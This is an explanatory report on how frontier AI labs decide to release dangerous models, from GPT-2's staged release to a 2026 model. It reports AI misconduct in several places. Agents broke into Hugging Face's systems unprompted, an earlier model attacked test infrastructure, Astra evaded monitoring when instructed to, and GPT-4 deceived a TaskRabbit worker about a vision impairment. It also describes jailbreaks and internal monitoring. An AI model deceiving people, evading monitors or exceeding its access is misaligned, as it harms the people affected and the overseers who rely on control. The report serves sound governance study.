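# Frontier AI release decisions: how labs choose who gets access to dangerous capabilities and when

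## What a lab decides between finishing a model and releasing it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When a lab finishes training a model, it has a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and nobody outside the company can use the model yet. The lab then makes a release decision, which settles who may use the model, in what form, under what conditions and from what date. This is a commercial decision for most software, but for frontier models it is also a safety decision because they now have dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or working out how to make a biological weapon.

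Most of these abilities, including those used in cybersecurity, also have legitimate uses, so a lab cannot just remove them. Suppose a web browser has a bug that lets a specially written page run commands on a visitor's computer. An engineer who wants to fix the bug has to find it first, and often writes an exploit (a working attack) to prove that it matters. A criminal takes the same steps, but then puts the page online, while the engineer reports the bug to the people who maintain the browser.

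OpenAI encountered a similar case while testing GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model took over a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine once the browser opened an HTML file. In a separate test, the model found two zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, and used them in an attack. OpenAI then began disclosing both to the maintainers.

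### From a trained model to general availability

Most releases end in general availability, when any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model. Before that, a lab measures what the model can do, attacks it, builds safeguards and gets approval from its own management. It may also let a government test the model, and it often gives a small group of users access first. The steps overlap and their order varies. Astra is a convenient example because OpenAI published dated accounts of most of these steps.

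Testers compare a model's results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a lab says it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned with harm on the scale of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

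OpenAI estimates what a determined attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. OpenAI runs automated tests first and can add expert assessments or laboratory studies if the results look worrying or unclear.

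Tests also become less reliable over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried about contamination (test material leaking into training data). It built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. No single score is enough to decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet Californian and European law, explains that some tests can rule out a threshold but can't prove that a model has reached it. In doubtful cases, OpenAI has treated the threshold as crossed. It did so with Astra. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it tightened its controls at once. It confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached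 that level.

In red-teaming, staff or outsiders deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail before others do. They often look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to successive versions over several months, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. For Astra, OpenAI also ran automated attacks on the model and retested known jailbreaks.

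A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. OpenAI groups safeguards by the claim each one supports: that users cannot get harmful help from the model, that the lab will catch them in time if they do, or that the people with access will not want to cause harm. Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, a lab might measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. For the second, it might test how many accounts red-teamers can open undetected.

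On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. This is why labs add other safeguards, including safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look harmful.

OpenAI also needed to guard against Astra attacking systems without a malicious user directing it. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI then built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the assigned task. In runs that simulated the original setting, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards attempted an attack 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

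OpenAI's internal reviewers can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of access. In practice, a worrying test result seldom leads to a lab simply approving or refusing release, because the lab can release the same model to fewer people or with more of its abilities blocked.

Outsiders may also test the model before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. The main government testers are CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. In its framework, OpenAI promises independent testing when it judges that a release warrants it and when such testing is "available and feasible", which leaves the company a good deal of discretion. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations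 test Astra. By November it had gone further. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to open a larger programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, later.

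### The forms access can take

A lab that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it and switch it off. This control weakens as the lab widens access, and the lab loses it entirely once the weights are public.

| Form of access | Who uses the model | What the lab can monitor | What the lab can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Its own staff and systems | All use, if it has built the tools to do so | The whole model, at any moment |
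| Government testers | Bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI | Whatever the testing terms allow | Access, though not what the testers have learned |
| Invited partners | Organisations the lab picks | Use by a short list of known organisations | Access, one organisation at a time |
| Verified users | People and organisations that apply and pass a check | Use by a known person or organisation | Access, and a banned user cannot easily return |
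| Everyone, with safeguards on | Any customer | Use by account, at a scale that demands automated monitoring | Accounts or the whole model, though banned users can try again under new names |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing on other people's machines | Nothing |

Trusted access covers invited partners and verified users. In April 2026, Anthropic chose to give invited partners access to its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since added ways for people to get access by verifying their identity.

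The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal deployment, which looks like one of the safer options in the table. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that its earlier monitoring did not cover every internal run in which a model could use tools. Under the new rules, automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. In the most serious cases, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors.

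OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded such monitoring when instructed to. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall, but this ability means that a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

Monitoring outside customers depends on records. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company retains data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look back for signs of misuse. For businesses that refuse to let a supplier keep any of their data, Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the safety checks on records held in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some vetted security customers may keep their no-retention terms.

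One model can appear in two rows of the table. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and offers the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, so by that measure the safeguards make the model only slightly less useful to ordinary users. They are a greater hindrance to people whose regular work is the kind being restricted.

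Publishing the weights is the one choice a lab cannot reverse. Anyone with a copy can train the model further and remove its refusals, so OpenAI's framework calls for testing a model with such extra training if the company plans to release its weights. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same, which is why the rules for dangerous models also cover encryption and staff access. Even with hosted access, a lab cannot take back answers the model has already given.

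### Who signs off

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reject their advice or decide without them. Under OpenAI's framework, the group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

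The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is the stronger check, because it can review decisions and demand information. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, and the board can reverse a decision. For the European Union, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee the risks.

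These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 still refers readers to them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it should halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In mid-August 2026, when Astra may have been at that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work. It set out the safeguards it thought necessary in *Path to Astra*, two days before the release. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this process, in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

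Anthropic works under its Responsible Scaling Policy, now at version 3.3. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the process set up by the February 2026 rewrite. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal model that the company thinks poses significant extra risk, and it explains why the company went ahead. Only in certain cases must the report be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects part of the board. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval before releasing any model above a set level of capability. They also object that the company largely judges its own progress. An April update partly addressed this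 by letting the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and requiring the Trust to approve the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026).

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model nears a threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers much the same topics as its rivals' documents: assessments against thresholds, outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks, and a trusted access programme called Fairwind.

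At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people responsible for each company's growth also make most of the safety decisions. Bodies that are somewhat independent of management mostly step in only in exceptional cases.

### What the decision-makers weigh

Holding a model back can harm some of the people the lab wants to protect. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including that of defenders. While defenders wait for access, flaws stay unfixed. But if attackers have no comparable model, restricting access gives the defenders who do have it a head start.

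Labs have a financial reason to release models widely. They recover the cost of training by selling access, and a short list of vetted customers will usually buy less than the whole market. Caution during development also adds expense and delay. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems that summer, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

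A lab also has to consider its rivals. Anthropic argues that a lab that slows down alone may only give the lead to less careful companies and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but add that a company that believes this should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

Much of this argument depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing tools already allow. Releasing a model that can find the browser flaw described earlier adds a great deal of risk if no model with that skill is available to download. If anyone can already download one, a second adds little, unless it is much cheaper or easier to use.

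The answer therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so it stays the same no matter what other companies publish. But when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards suffice, it considers rivals' current models, so that baseline changes as they release new ones. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic also lets marginal risk count, in which case its board and Trust must approve the Risk Report.

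Williams and Freund point out that such clauses give a company that wants to go ahead a reason to find the added risk small. Even if everyone is honest, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so several labs could each add a small risk they judge acceptable and together add a large one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor slows this buildup, but it ties the minimum standard to the least careful company.

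## 2019 to 2024: staged release, paid interfaces and the first written thresholds

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI had to judge how much harm publishing its language model GPT-2 would add, given that other groups might soon be able to copy it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write several paragraphs that stayed on topic, although it usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. Researchers normally published such models in full. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would instead withhold the model's weights, training code and dataset, and release a much smaller version for researchers to try.

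OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. It admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

At that point OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest. In May it switched from withholding the larger versions to a staged release, publishing them one at a time and studying the effects of each.

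| 2019 | Version published | Status of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI kept it in-house and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI began sharing it with partners in AI and security research |
| August | 774 million | Partners were still studying it, and OpenAI planned to release it within a few months |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI published the weights and code |

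(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

By August OpenAI had four research partners, each studying a different question. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further. Cornell researchers asked people to judge news articles, and 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI noted that a person had picked among the samples as they were generated, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the result overstates what the model could do alone.

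The fourth partner, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that extremists wanted the tool or would gain much from it.

Detecting machine-written text looked like a weak defence. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but its own caught about 95% of the full model's output. Even a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million posts written by people.

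OpenAI released the full model on November 5 (Synced, 2019). It based the decision partly on another Cornell survey, in which people rated the credibility of text from each version out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI argued that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. But OpenAI had itself published the 774-million version eleven weeks earlier. If a lab compares each model only with its previous release, a series of small increases can lead it to release a model that it would not have released in a single step.

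OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a later submission to the US government on open models, it said this had made it confident enough to publish the weights. The evidence is thin, since nobody can watch what people do with a downloaded model, and OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it could not know of every threat.

### Whether the fear was overstated

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics in language research as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special, others that OpenAI was holding it back to generate publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a few journalists had used the full model before the announcement while academics could not, and that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without seriously assessing any of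 them.

EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its choice as "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the software's maker has fixed it. No software maker can issue a fix for convincing fake text, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication.

The most developed argument for publishing GPT-2 was Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it. People are better protected against faked photos when they know photos can be faked, and Zhang credited this awareness for the modest harm Photoshop had done. He therefore thought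 OpenAI should spread knowledge of GPT-2 as widely as possible, or at least commit to a release date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the full GPT-2 model hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from copying the work. She had a point about copying, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had rebuilt the model, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that OpenAI had slowed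 work on countermeasures more than replication, because the best tools for spotting machine-written text were the models that wrote it.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed in the same article that staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but thought it might be useful as a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, similarly argued that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

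The critics have the stronger argument about GPT-2. But Zhang's case for openness depended on the harm being deception, and he accepted strict controls on anything like a biological weapon. His argument therefore doesn't support publishing a model that could help someone build one.

### GPT-3 and the paid interface

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its next and much larger model, on its own computers instead of repeating GPT-2's staged release. In June 2020 it opened an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back. Access began as a private beta for approved customers.

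OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing its weights. Sales would help pay for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and the company could change or end access if an application turned out to be harmful. The first reason matters for later release decisions because keeping GPT-3's weights private let OpenAI earn money as well as guard against misuse, while holding back GPT-2 had earned it nothing.

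OpenAI first decided which developers could join the beta, then required each application to pass a production review before it could go live. Reviewers asked who the end users would be, what the developer would do about misuse, and how open-ended the application was. They considered an application riskier if it let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject, and safer if a human checked the output or it kept to one topic. OpenAI could cut off a customer whose application caused harm or had too few protections.

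OpenAI soon used these powers over AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that a company called Latitude had built on GPT-3. According to Techdirt, a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children, and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude added a filter, but players complained that it also blocked innocent text.

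A harder case from September 2021 involved Jason Rohrer, a game designer who ran a service that let people build their own chatbots. One man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. According to Futurism, OpenAI told Rohrer to limit the project to prevent misuse or shut it down. The Next Web (2021), which thought the company was right, reported only that OpenAI had declined to renew his access. Rohrer called OpenAI "unimaginative, uncurious people". A developer who had downloaded GPT-2 could have ignored an instruction to limit or shut down a project.

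OpenAI also learned from monitoring that it had prepared for the wrong misuse. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had worried most about political influence operations, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger. OpenAI could not have seen any of this if it had published the weights, though its count of hundreds includes only the actors it caught.

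As its tools improved, OpenAI relied less on approving people in advance. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed applications, supplied a free content filter and banned outputs including malware, spam and political campaigning. A year later it opened ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot, to anyone who made an account, although in 2020 it had treated such chatbots as among the riskiest things a customer could build.

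### Structured access and the release gradient

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into theory. It started from the fact that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. Publishing the file gives away both, but a lab that runs the model on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

Shevlane argued that labs could not get the same control by publishing only some of the information, because a user either knows too little to use a technology at all or knows enough to use it for both good and bad purposes. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies, while the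 rest could not use it at all.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A lab can build them into the model by training it to refuse some requests, or into its procedures by having staff vet customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls, but this second set fails once a lab publishes the weights.

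One objection is that this puts power in the hands of a few companies, which also profit from selling access. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead. He also questioned whether giving everyone the technology spreads power, since people would be free to use it but would have no say in how others used it, and an employee can't use surveillance software to monitor their boss. These are good answers to the claim that open release is democratic, but they are a weaker defence of GPT-3's actual release, because no public body helped decide who got access.

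Irene Solaiman, who had been the lead writer of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and had since moved to Hugging Face, argued that labs have options between open and closed release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed systems, such as DeepMind's Gopher; staged release; models hosted behind a website; access through an API; downloadable weights; and fully open systems whose makers also publish the training data and code, such as BLOOM from the BigScience research community. Greater openness lets outsiders study a system more thoroughly but makes it harder for the developer to control.

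Her survey of systems from 2018 to 2022 found that developers had closed or limited more language models since GPT-2. Large companies tended to keep their most powerful models closed, while small groups founded on openness published theirs. She also described how Stability AI lost control of a staged release in 2022. The company offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later.

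### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. It had learned about GPT-2's risks by releasing smaller versions first, but it spent the months before GPT-4's release testing versions of the model itself. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes what more than 50 outside experts found. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks 41 testers by name and adds that taking part did not mean they endorsed OpenAI's plans to deploy the model.

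Some testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The model sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy, mostly by finding public information that was hard to locate. Its longer answers were often vague or wrong, and testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. It could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing exploits for them. One tester connected it to chemical databases and a purchasing tool and had it find a substitute for a leukaemia drug that was available from a supplier. The same method might have worked for a dangerous compound.

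The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid shutdown, and found that it could not. In one task, the model claimed to have a vision impairment and persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a test meant to keep out bots.

ARC's negative result applied only to an earlier version of the model, which the group could not train further. Further training might have improved that version's performance, and the final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need the final version and the ability to train it further before anyone could judge the released model reliably.

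In response to the tests, OpenAI trained the model to refuse many harmful requests and added new classifiers to its monitoring. An early version wrote a social media profile for a white nationalist on request, but the launch version refused. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, four days before release. The outside experts had therefore spent months with earlier versions, and OpenAI had very little time to act on a bad result in the last one.

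There is less sign that the tests affected the decision to release. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between labs. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow that competition, but OpenAI did not wait. Some members of the public had already been using GPT-4 for five weeks through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as Microsoft revealed on launch day. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had also tried GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

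Nathan Labenz, one of the named testers, said in November 2023 that OpenAI had given the group little guidance and that the safeguards in a supposedly safer version were easy to get around. Even so, people came to judge later launches against GPT-4's testing. In 2025 the Financial Times quoted a GPT-4 tester as saying that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

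### The first written thresholds

OpenAI had not said in advance what test result would stop the release of GPT-4. Over the next 14 months, three labs published policies that tied test results to required safeguards: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The labs timed their tests by "effective compute", a measure of how much a model has been trained, adjusted for improvements in method.

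| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3): the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or shows early signs of acting autonomously | "High" or "Critical" risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion or autonomy | "Critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research |
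| How often to test | At every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | At every twofold rise | At every sixfold rise, and after every three months of further training |
| What crossing it triggered | Much stronger security for the weights, and release only if expert red-teamers found no meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse | Stronger security, and release only if safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium" | A response plan, with security and deployment measures chosen from a graded list |
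| If safeguards were not ready | Pause training of more powerful models | No release; no further development if the risk stayed "Critical" | Put deployment or development on hold, or add other measures such as more precise tests |

Anthropic borrowed its levels from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2, meaning they might give some information about weapons, but none reliable enough to be very useful. A model could reach ASL-3 between two rounds of testing, so the company designed its tests to give a warning well before that level. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It also kept an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe.

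OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. A model was rated "High" for weapons of mass destruction if, for example, it could help someone with basic training in a relevant field create such a threat. OpenAI could still release that model if its safeguards lowered the second score to "Medium". This made sense for a company that ran its models behind an interface, but the decision then depended on how well the safeguards had been tested. If someone found a universal jailbreak after launch, the model would return to its first score while the public was already using it.

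Google DeepMind promised the least. Its biosecurity threshold was similar to its rivals' and covered models that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. But the company could respond to a warning by running better tests instead of pausing, and it did not expect the whole framework to be in operation until early 2025.

All three companies wrote their own thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged the results. The frameworks added a public promise that outsiders could hold the companies to, and at Anthropic and OpenAI it included a commitment to stop. The promise was easy to keep at first because, through the end of 2024, none of the three announced that a model had crossed a line that would have blocked its release. The labs later softened several of these commitments.

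### GPT-4o and the complaints about rushed testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with speech and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024. It was the company's first major launch since publishing its framework. Two months later the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the framework's tests into one week to meet the launch date. One person told the paper that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

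In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to check their results. According to its sources, an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's standard for persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August, had rated persuasion just inside "Medium", a level that permitted release.

The one-week figure covers only the framework's tests. OpenAI ran outside red-teaming in four phases, starting with 10 people in early March and ending in late June, more than six weeks after the launch. The last phase used the full iPhone app. OpenAI had released text and image features first and held back the new voice mode. In June it delayed voice again, partly to improve how the model detected and refused certain content, and the first paying users got it at the end of July. OpenAI staged this release by ability, whereas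 in 2019 it had staged one by model size, and this time unfinished safety work did contribute to a delay.

The complaints still matter a good deal, because OpenAI rushed the tests that its own framework required before release. Jan Leike, who had led the company's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same week and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

### Governments get an early look

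Outside testers had so far worked at a lab's invitation and often under its confidentiality terms. At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed in principle that governments should be able to test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had still not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute that access. Clark, by then at Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

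Anthropic let the UK AI Safety Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute. On August 29 the US institute, since renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The companies signed voluntarily, and the US institute had no power to stop a release.

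The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, later, o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and also tried to bypass Claude's safeguards. They said their time was limited, without specifying how much they had, and called their findings preliminary.

The American testers found that the new Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, slightly below the 35% solved by the best earlier model in their comparison. OpenAI's o1 solved 45%, including some cryptography problems that no other model in the comparison had solved. The most worrying result was that publicly known jailbreaks defeated Claude's safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model on October 22. The release was consistent with its own policy because it had judged the model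 to be below ASL-3, so the model did not yet need safeguards that could withstand expert attack.

The institutes published their report on Claude four weeks after that release, and their report on o1 thirteen days after OpenAI released the full model on December 5, so customers could not have used either report to decide whether to trust the model on its first day. Neither company said that the joint tests had delayed or changed a launch, although either may have made small fixes without saying so. Governments had no real say over release dates until 2026.

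## 2025: releasing models whose biological risk could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed them, and said only that it could not rule this out. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Perrigo, TIME, 2025) called the launch the first real test of the company's policy.

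Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had been in force for eight days. Anthropic explained at launch that a model needs the stricter safeguards if it reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" one.

The second condition matters because most of Anthropic's tests are "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold but can't prove that it has crossed one. Proving that requires a "rule-in" test, which is much harder to run because it usually involves a trial with people. For a time, a model can therefore perform too well to be ruled out but not well enough to prove that it has crossed the threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic treats the model as dangerous in the meantime.

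### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic compares this help with what tools available in 2023 could provide, and concentrates on biology, where it thinks the worst-case harm is greatest.

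In the main trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic uses this design because a quiz can measure what a model knows but not how much it helps people who can already search the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps of the process.

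The control group scored 25% on average, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic launched alongside it, scored 42%. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, the company's analysis treated a fivefold improvement as dangerous and anything up to 2.8 times as acceptable. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic called it close enough that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The margins of error support that reading. The groups were too small to settle the matter, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. At the extremes of those margins, the model could have multiplied scores by as little as 1.3 or as much as 6.3.

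Other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
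| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that gets past several screening methods | None | None |

In the virology tasks, the model had to work through how to acquire a pathogen by itself, including the laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored 83%, above the rule-in line, but this was the best of five attempts. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned both models over three days. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but both models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

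Some tests were no longer very useful. Opus 4 beat human experts on a set of virology questions, but Anthropic's previous model had too, and the company had released that model under ordinary safeguards.

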